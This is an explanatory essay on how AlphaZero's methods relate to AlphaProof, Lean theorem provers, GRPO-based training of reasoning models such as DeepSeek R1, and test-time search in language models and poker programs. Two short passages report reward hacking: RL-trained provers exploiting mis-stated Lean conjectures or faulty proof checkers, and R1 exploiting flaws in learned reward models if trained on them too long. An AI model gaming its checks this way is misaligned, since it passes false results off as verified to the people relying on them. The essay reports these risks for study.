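For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, which means it keeps training after it receives the problem. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it generates millions of related variants and learns from them. If the problem is a claim about all whole numbers, for example, one variant might cover only even numbers, and another might ask for a weaker result. AlphaProof can prove some of these variants,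 and training on the proofs may help it prove harder ones and eventually solve the original problem.

Like an opponent in self-play, the variants give the program tasks at which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Kripner and Straka describe a similar feature of AlphaProof's main training, a "matchmaker" that chooses theorems to practise on and gives less time to those the prover always solves or has never solved.

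Variants are less reliable than an opponent, however, because they don't exploit the program's weaknesses, and they help only if some are solvable and teach something that the original problem requires. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the training is specific to one problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) mentions an extension of another Lean system, Kimina-Prover, that uses the same method.

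AlphaProof has six of AlphaZero's eight ingredients: a policy that guides the search, a value estimate, tree search, training on what the search finds, an exact simulator and an automatic reward. It lacks self-play, and it relies heavily on human data, both in pretraining and in the problems it practises on. In its use of human data, it resembles the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol more than it resembles AlphaZero. Hassabis's claim of direct reuse does hold for the search, whose three phases Kripner and Straka trace to AlphaZero and to Sampled MuZero, the MuZero variant that AlphaTensor also drew on. But other researchers had used tree search to prove theorems before AlphaZero, and Kripner and Straka credit Holophrasm, an earlier Metamath prover, with introducing neural networks to this kind of search.

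### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each. Of the five non-geometry problems in 2024, AlphaProof solved the two in algebra and the one in number theory, but neither of the two in combinatorics. One of the three it solved was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved.

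A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. The gold threshold was 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

DeepMind's systems worked under easier conditions than the students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. People also translated the problems into formal language by hand, although DeepMind had a model for translating its training problems. A translation error that is harmless in training would ruin an answer in a contest, because AlphaProof could correctly prove the wrong statement.

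Some Olympiad problems require finding an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, before there is anything to prove. In a Lean forum thread started by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader quotes the *Nature* paper's explanation of how the team handled these problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an ordinary language model, used Python to propose hundreds of candidate answers to each problem, and the correct one was always among them. Because AlphaProof can disprove statements as well as prove them, it could then identify the correct answer and prove it.

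AlphaGeometry 2 works differently from AlphaProof. A language model suggests points or lines to add to a diagram, and a conventional program deduces what follows. In the 2024 problem, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two existing ones, which revealed the similar triangles the proof needed. The language model learned from artificially generated examples. Google DeepMind mentions AlphaZero only in connection with AlphaProof, not AlphaGeometry 2, which earned seven of the 28 points.

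### Gold medals in ordinary language

During the 2024 contest, DeepMind also tested a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language and didn't need the problems translated into a formal one. DeepMind reported only that it "showed great promise". This approach replaced AlphaProof in 2025. That July, DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several solutions in parallel, had solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems in English and finished within the students' time limit.

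DeepMind has published little about the method. In its announcement, DeepMind mentioned new reinforcement learning techniques, training data that included theorem proving, a collection of good solutions, and general advice on Olympiad problems. That isn't enough to test Hassabis's description of the approach as "inspired by AlphaGo", or to establish whether any of AlphaProof's proofs were in the training data. In the forum thread, a reader asked Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, whether the switch meant that AlphaProof's approach was lacking, but received no answer.

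OpenAI reported the same score on the same problems, also in ordinary language and without tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), former Olympiad medallists graded the proofs for the company. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation at test time. His colleague Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". OpenAI kept the technical details private too.

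These results show that a program can win a gold medal without searching through Lean proofs during the contest. Formal proofs may still have played a part in training, which neither company has described fully. Without Lean, both companies needed experts to confirm that the proofs were correct, which is practical for six problems but much harder for hundreds.

### Finding a proof first and checking it later

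In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt. Each took, on average, computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

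OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Lean is designed to catch this kind of error. Nobody outside OpenAI had verified the claims when The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* appeared.

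Other recent results used the same division of labour, in which a language model finds the argument and a different system turns it into Lean. Two of them concern open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument for problem 728, and Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, solved the main case of problem 1051 in ordinary language. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), Aletheia repeatedly writes, criticises and revises a proof, and also searches the mathematical literature.

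*LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the Lean version of the paper on problem 1051, which came later, runs to 8,513 lines. Aristotle failed to formalise the same paper after tens of hours. Writing a formal proof can be a substantial task even with a correct argument to follow.

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover on a public collection of formalised conjectures and found several that didn't match what their authors intended. The Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional spaces, lacked a necessary assumption, and the prover produced a short disproof. Kripner and Straka found that an interface to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they rechecked each finished proof separately. A prover trained by reinforcement learning could learn to exploit either kind of error,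 much as MuZero's video agent exploited a flawed measure of picture quality.

### Lean provers with and without a tree

Of the many other Lean provers researchers have built since 2024, Aristotle is the closest to AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as combining a proof-search model, Monte Carlo tree search and informal reasoning, and reports that it reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. Tree search in Lean, supported by informal reasoning, was therefore still competitive that year.

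Many other provers treat Lean code as ordinary text and let a language model write the whole proof. Kripner and Straka compare published scores on MiniF2F, a standard set of problems from olympiads and undergraduate courses.

| Prover | How it looks for a proof | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | Tree search like AlphaProof's, with separate branches for separate goals | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | Simpler tree search that always extends the most promising line | 72.95% |
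| BFS-Prover-V2, largest version | The same | 86.1%, or 95.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as planner |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Writes whole proofs after reasoning in text | 88.1% |
| Seed-Prover | Writes whole proofs, with heavy use of feedback from Lean | 99.6% |

The scores show that a strong language model can reach the top of this test without AlphaProof's search. The table doesn't show that tree search is harmful, because NanoProof is a small network that its two developers trained from scratch, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation AlphaProof used, while the others build on large pretrained language models.

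The experiments by Moalla and colleagues at Meta are more informative, because many of them use the same language model with different methods. Their program, h1, uses a language model without a search tree or value network. The model edits a Lean file and receives a list of errors and open goals after each edit. When it submits a proof, a separate program checks it. If the proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues, sometimes for hundreds of rounds.

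With the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 produced Lean proofs for all six problems of the 2026 Olympiad, at an average cost of about $8 each. Another company, Axiom, had translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions. The loop also solved 50 with a cheap open model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated limit of less than 30 cents per problem, and it solved 78 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models' training data may have included some of the solutions, which would make the comparison unfair to AlphaProof. For the 2026 Olympiad, Moalla and colleagues chose a model that predated the problems.

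h1 doesn't search a tree, but it depends on frequent feedback from Lean. It edits a proof in small steps, while a similar program, AxProverBase, rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback. With the same language model and budget, h1 solved 69 of 100 university competition problems and AxProverBase solved 18. Without its tools for searching the library, inspecting goals and testing fragments of a proof, h1 solved 49. The model works much better when it can try a small step and see the result, as a simulator allows in a game.

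### AlphaProof as a tool for a language model

DeepMind has since made AlphaProof one part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, which it described in May 2026. The larger system's design resembles AlphaEvolve's. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that the system keeps a collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps. Agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly modify the sketches and can call AlphaProof to search for a proof that fills a single gap. The system finishes when a sketch has no gaps left and passes a final check.

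Nexus, working on its own for hours or days, solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about number sequences, typically for a few hundred dollars each, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. DeepMind also tested a basic version, a single agent in a simple loop. Moalla and colleagues note that on some problems, running the basic version repeatedly was more successful and cheaper than using the full system.

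They then tested h1 on six of the Erdős problems, using the same language model as Nexus. On the five that every system solved at least once, one long attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average cost of $121 per success. The full version of Nexus succeeded 76% of the time, at $317. These results suggest that a large system that includes AlphaProof's tree search is often no better than a persistent language model with good access to Lean. However, they don't isolate the effect of AlphaProof, because the full version also adds evolving sketches, parallel agents and models that rate the sketches.

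The sixth problem, number 125, is an exception. All sixteen attempts with h1 failed because Lean ran out of time, but the full version of Nexus solved it. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* describes how the agent divided the proof into six smaller goals, called AlphaProof on them, and broke the steps that failed into simpler lemmas. One problem can't establish how often this help is necessary, but the result fits with AlphaProof's search being best at exploring many short sequences of tactics for a goal that someone else has already stated precisely.

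Kripner and Straka argue that it is too early to call tree search obsolete. Comparisons usually leave out the enormous amount of computation used to pretrain the language models, and nobody has tested small search-based provers against large language models with the same total computation. Until recently, researchers outside the large companies couldn't run this test, because the developers of AlphaProof and its closest relatives had released neither their training data nor working code.

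## Is the training of reasoning language models the same as AlphaZero's?

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025 and described its training method in detail, which the developers of the 2025 gold-medal models did not do. The method uses an automatic reward, as AlphaZero's did, but it has no tree search, value network or opponent, and it starts from a pretrained language model instead of random play.

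Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek used the simplest form of the method to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that it built before R1. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DeepSeek-R1*) started with a language model that had only been pretrained and repeated the following cycle.

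1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 512 questions. It has to put its chain of thought between one pair of tags and its final answer between another.
2. A program scores each answer. In mathematics it compares the final result with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for keeping to the format.
3. For each question, the program compares every answer's reward with the average of the 16.
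4. Training raises the probability of answers that scored above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. It does this in 16 updates, each based on 512 answers.
5. The updated model writes the next set of answers.

R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates, while AlphaZero learned chess from 44 million games. The researchers did not grade R1-Zero's chains of thought or give it worked solutions to imitate, because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what it could discover.

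During training, R1-Zero's first-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students in which every answer is a number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers, it reached 86.7%. These were strong results for early 2025, when OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, scored 79.2%. R1-Zero's chains of thought also grew much longer during training, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often.

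### Scoring an answer against its group

DeepSeek calls its training rule group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each answer receives an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training favours or discourages it:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

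| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer affects training most when few of the other answers are correct. If the model's eight answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this prevents the model from learning from problems beyond its current ability.

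The training then adjusts the network to increase the average, over all answers, of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, training would gain nothing by making a correct answer more than 20% likelier, which stops one batch from changing the model too much.

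Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct 5,000-token solution includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Only comparison with many other answers can show that the detour doesn't help. AlphaZero gets more detailed guidance because, at each position, its search compares the possible moves and gives the policy network a separate target.

### R1-Zero against the eight ingredients

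| Ingredient of AlphaZero | In R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Policy prior | A pretrained language model, which writes the answers itself instead of guiding a search |
| Value estimate | None; the group's average reward takes its place |
| Search when acting | No tree; the model writes a single chain of thought |
| Search-made training targets | None; the model learns from its own sampled answers |
| Self-play | None; the questions come from a fixed set |
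| Exact simulator | Adding a token gives the next state exactly, but nothing uses this to look ahead |
| Automatic outcome reward | Yes |
| No human data | No worked solutions in the reinforcement learning, but pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books |

The reward is the one ingredient of AlphaZero's training that R1-Zero clearly keeps, but R1-Zero uses it differently. AlphaZero trains its policy on targets produced by search and its value estimate on the results of games, as *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) summarises. R1-Zero uses the result to train the policy directly.

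DeepSeek left out the value network for practical reasons. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, trains a value network that is usually about as large as the language model. The supplement to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, adds that the value of an unfinished chain of thought is hard to predict, because the model may later notice and correct a mistake. A chess player can't take back a blunder, so a bad position more reliably leads to a loss.

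In DeepSeek's comparison, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after tuning. The tuned setting relies on the final reward instead of the value network's predictions along the way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO with five methods that have no value network. On held-out competition problems, PPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.2% to 26.8%, and the others reached between 23.8% and 28.1%. AlphaGo, by contrast, played much worse without its value network.

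The two also differ just as much in search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. R1-Zero writes 16 complete answers to a question and never returns to a half-finished one to try a different continuation. DeepSeek tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero but could not use it to improve the model repeatedly.

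The lack of an opponent matters less for the algorithm than for the difficulty of the training problems. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes a single-player version of AlphaZero that changes only the value network's target, and AlphaTensor and AlphaDev also worked without an opponent. But a self-play opponent keeps the difficulty right as the system improves, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. R1's reinforcement learning used about 26,000 mathematics questions, plus others in programming, science and logic. It excluded mathematical proofs because the researchers had no reliable way to check them automatically.

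In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times over on a fixed set of mathematics problems, with the model generating eight answers to each problem every time. The share of problems it answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went into problems the model could already solve. Developers can filter out questions that have become too easy, and some researchers have models write new ones.

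### Why training cannot start from random text

Two players who choose moves at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so AlphaZero had real wins and losses to learn from in its first hour. A language model with random weights would have no correct answers to learn from. If it chose from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Every answer in every group would be wrong, so every advantage would be zero.

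Pretraining makes correct answers common enough to turn up during reinforcement learning. Before that stage, R1-Zero averaged 15.6% on AIME. If a model solves a problem at that rate, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%.

DeepSeek's failures also suggest that the starting model matters. The company first tried the method on two smaller models, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. R1-Zero's starting model has 671 billion.

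What a model learns in pretraining seems to matter as well as its size. Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, also has 7 billion parameters, yet it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Its developers' own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%.

Some of what R1-Zero learned in pretraining may have come from other AI systems. DeepSeek acknowledges in its supplement that the web pages in the pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek hadn't added them intentionally. The experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B was partly a check on this. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it can't have learned from the chains of thought of o1 or any later reasoning model.

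### Policy gradients and STaR

The training of reasoning models has two main ancestors, and neither is AlphaZero. One is policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to higher rewards. An early example is REINFORCE, from 1992. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced another such method, PPO, in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI then used PPO to train OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 by self-play and beat the world champions in 2019.

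OpenAI later applied PPO to language models. For InstructGPT in 2022, people ranked the model's answers, a second network learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the model to produce answers that this network scored highly. DeepSeek replaced PPO with GRPO and, for reasoning problems, replaced the learned preferences with an automatic check. So games contributed to the training of reasoning models, but largely through PPO, which uses no tree search and was developed outside the AlphaGo line.

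R1-Zero's training is closer to one stage of the 2016 AlphaGo's training than to AlphaZero's. That stage improved a policy learned from human play, using the results of games played without search. R1-Zero also starts from human data and learns from the results of complete answers. The main differences are that R1-Zero has no opponent and does a different kind of task. AlphaGo's successors, starting with AlphaGo Zero, dropped this stage and learned from search instead.

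The other ancestor is STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model writes chains of thought for a set of problems, then trains on those that end in the correct answer. The improved model then solves more problems, and the cycle repeats.

STaR resembles expert iteration, with a checker in place of the search. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, all the answers that remain after checking are still correct, so the model learns to imitate something better than its average output. The expert in expert iteration need not be a tree search, so STaR shares the principle without using AlphaZero's algorithm. AlphaProof is closer to AlphaZero because it finds its successful proofs by tree search.

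Policy gradients and STaR are also closely related mathematically. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the method doesn't subtract the average reward, a policy-gradient update makes the correct answers more likely, as STaR does. GRPO subtracts the average, so it also makes the wrong answers less likely.

### From R1-Zero to later models

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it released for general use, in four stages.

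| Stage of R1's training | AIME 2024 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a few thousand examples, mostly R1-Zero's answers rewritten in a more readable style | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0% |
| Imitation of about 600,000 checked reasoning answers and 200,000 other examples | 78.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% |

In the third stage, the model from the second stage wrote several answers to each question and Guo and colleagues kept only the correct ones, which amounts to one large round of STaR. In the last stage, learned reward models scored answers for helpfulness and safety. The researchers used these models only for the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because they found that longer training with them could teach the model to exploit their flaws. R1 scored less than two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It improved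 mainly at following instructions and giving answers people preferred.

Other developers of open models adopted similar recipes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, says Alibaba's Qwen 3 used a recipe like R1's. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that developers generally apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from example answers. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes two rounds of training with verifiable rewards, one after the model learned from example answers and another after it was trained on human preferences. Nvidia trained the model on all types of task at once, because training on one type often permanently worsened performance on others.

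Most of these models therefore learn to imitate examples before they start reinforcement learning, as the 2016 version of AlphaGo did. Developers have not published comparable recipes for the leading closed models, which may be trained differently.

### New abilities or more reliable answers?

AlphaZero's skill at chess cannot have come from pretraining, because it had none. A reasoning model is pretrained, so reinforcement learning may have given it new abilities, or may have made it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally.

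Researchers try to separate these by giving a model many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If the chance of solving a problem on each attempt is p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 10.5%, and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90% and lowers the rate on the harder one to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. The trained model is much more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but it can no longer solve the harder problem.

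Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve images. Trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows one model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems it had not trained on.

| Updates with GRPO | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
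|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the original model solved 23 in at least one attempt. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The original model might have guessed some of the answers, so the researchers read its correct responses to the hardest problems it had solved. For most of those problems, at least one response contained a valid chain of thought. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original ones.

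They attribute the difference from AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible texts and to the pretrained prior. Pretraining makes it possible for the model to find correct answers, but it also limits the search for new ones, because text very different from what the model would normally write is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

Later studies dispute the strongest version of this conclusion. Chen and colleagues followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before training, and a noticeable share became solvable early in training. However, the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports a similar balance for GRPO. The trained model lost 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve and newly solved 5.4%. Training can therefore make some new problems solvable even when the total number of solvable problems falls.

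Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't make it newly solvable. The practice does make the model repeat its most common solutions more often. In their experiment, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, but their formulation gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, which can still push the model away from its usual mistakes.

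These results do not prove that training created wholly new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a problem that seems newly solvable may have been solvable before training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce every solution with unlimited attempts, so the test only measures what a model can find with a practical amount of computing.

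The model that reinforcement learning starts from may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at different stages of pretraining and found that it raised both pass@1 and pass@32, the chances of solving a problem in one attempt and in 32. When the models first imitated correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1. This evidence is inconclusive, because Yue and colleagues also started from pretrained models in mathematics, and 32 attempts may be too few to show the losses they found.

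Most of these experiments used models far smaller than R1-Zero's. Longer training might also expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues left that possibility open, and Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training had this effect.

Their own method adds help from a teacher model. It finds problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, has the teacher write solutions to 20 of them, and trains the model on these before using GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the original models', while ordinary training had lowered it by 0.5 points. But the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can discover them on its own. In DeepSeek's experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning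 and 72.6% when trained to imitate R1's answers instead.

The evidence so far suggests that training small open models with verifiable rewards mainly makes them more reliable. They become able to solve some new problems, but often lose the ability to solve about as many or more. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) offers similar evidence for arithmetic, where training changed which outputs a model favoured but not how it represented reasoning errors internally. Outside researchers have little evidence on whether the same is true of the largest models, which are trained for much longer.

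In 2016, AlphaGo's developers found that reinforcement learning made the policy network stronger on its own but less useful inside the search. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns of the same effect in reasoning models. Training that removes rare correct answers can improve a model's first attempt but make the model less useful to a search that needs varied candidates.

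## Do language models search at test time as AlphaZero does?

Reasoning models do extra computation on a problem before they answer, and developers often call this search. The word covers four procedures, only one of which works like AlphaZero's search. That procedure grows a tree of partial solutions and scores its branches along the way. R1 does not use it, and OpenAI has published nothing showing that o1 does.

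### Four procedures for one problem

Suppose someone asks a language model for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, not the tempting 45, because the car spends twice as long on the slow leg. If the road is 60 km long, the car covers 120 km in three hours.

- With one long chain of thought, the model might write 45, test it on a 60 km road, notice the mistake and correct it to 40. All of this happens in a single text, and the model itself decides when to go back.
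- With voting, the model answers the question several times from scratch, and a program returns the most common answer.
- With ranking, also called best-of-N, the model again writes several complete solutions. A scorer, usually a second network, rates each one, and the program returns the solution with the highest score.
- With tree search, the model writes several possible first steps. A scorer rates these unfinished attempts, and the program asks the model to continue the promising ones.

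Suppose the model writes eight solutions, and the scorer rates them as follows.

| Answer | Solutions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 45 km/h | 5 | 0.62, 0.41, 0.38, 0.30, 0.22 |
| 40 km/h | 3 | 0.91, 0.74, 0.55 |

Voting returns 45 and ranking returns 40. But if the scorer had given 0.95 to one well-written wrong solution, ranking would have failed too.

Drawing more samples would not fix the vote. If each solution has a three-in-eight chance of being right and all the wrong ones give 45, a vote among 800 solutions will almost certainly return 45. Ranking has more room to improve, because the chance that at least one of eight solutions is correct is 1 − (5/8)⁸, or about 98%, and a perfect scorer would always pick a correct solution when there is one. A real scorer gains less, and a larger sample is also more likely to include a wrong solution that it scores too highly.

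Tree search can save computation by scoring partial solutions. If a scorer gives 0.2 to "average the two speeds" and 0.8 to "find the total time", the program can put most of its remaining computation into the second approach. The simplest version, beam search, keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step and permanently discards the rest. MCTS keeps the whole tree, counts the visits to each branch and can return to branches it has explored little.

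### How far voting and ranking go

Voting needs no scorer, so it is the easiest way to improve answers with more computation. Minerva, a language model that Google trained for mathematics in 2022, is an early example. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, reports in *RL for LLMs* (2026) that voting raised Minerva's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but stops helping before 100 samples. Liu, in notes on Brown's talk (*Appendix B. Guest Lecture*), gives two reasons for the plateau. Samples from one model tend to share the same mistakes, and the correct answer may not be the most common.

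Ranking can do better. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a scorer on mathematical solutions and used it to choose among computer programs. The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

| Model that writes the programs | One program | Voting | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 14.2% | 15.6% | 22.6% |
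| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 25.8% | 28.2% | 30.3% |
| QwQ, a reasoning model, 32 billion | 36.1% | 40.1% | 41.9% |

The scorer helped the weakest model most. On another programming test, BigCodeBench, it did not help QwQ, which scored 54.3% with one program and 54.2% with ranking. The comparison with voting is also uneven, because the scorer had 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the smallest model whose programs it ranked, while voting needs no extra model. The table does not include results for a model of that size writing the programs itself, so part of the gain may come from using a larger model.

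### Thinking time as a substitute for training

The hope that language models could improve by thinking more came partly from games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search can replace training. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move on the largest board.

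Each tenfold increase in training computation let the program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time computation. A program that needed 150 units of computation per move could manage with 10 after ten times as much training. This works only until the search has shrunk to a single position.

Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation at test time than in training, and he was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in all of them. He found that the two trade off at similar rates, but training happens once and search is repeated at every move. The more games a program will play, the more sense it makes to put computation into training rather than search. Hex on a small board is an easy case, though,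 as the best networks matched perfect play and the fastest reached that level in under three hours on one graphics processor.

Brown's own evidence comes from poker. He and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A poker program can't search forward from the current position as a Go program does, because the opponent's cards are hidden. Its best play also depends on what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier in the hand.

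*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how Libratus deals with this. Before play, the program computes a rough strategy for the whole game, grouping similar situations and treating each group as one. During play, it works out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it has reached, while keeping it consistent with the rough one.

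They tested the method on three simplified forms of poker. The measure is how much a perfect opponent could win from the program per hand, in thousandths of the big blind (a compulsory bet), so lower is better. The last column shows results for their most aggressive variant.

| Game | Groups | Rough strategy alone | With solving during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
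| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

The benefit of solving during play, relative to using a finer strategy, varied even between poker games. In the small flop game, solving improved results about as much as making the rough strategy 150 times finer. The relative benefit was slightly smaller in the large flop game and much larger in turn hold'em, where the coarsest strategy with solving lost only a third as much as the finest strategy without it.

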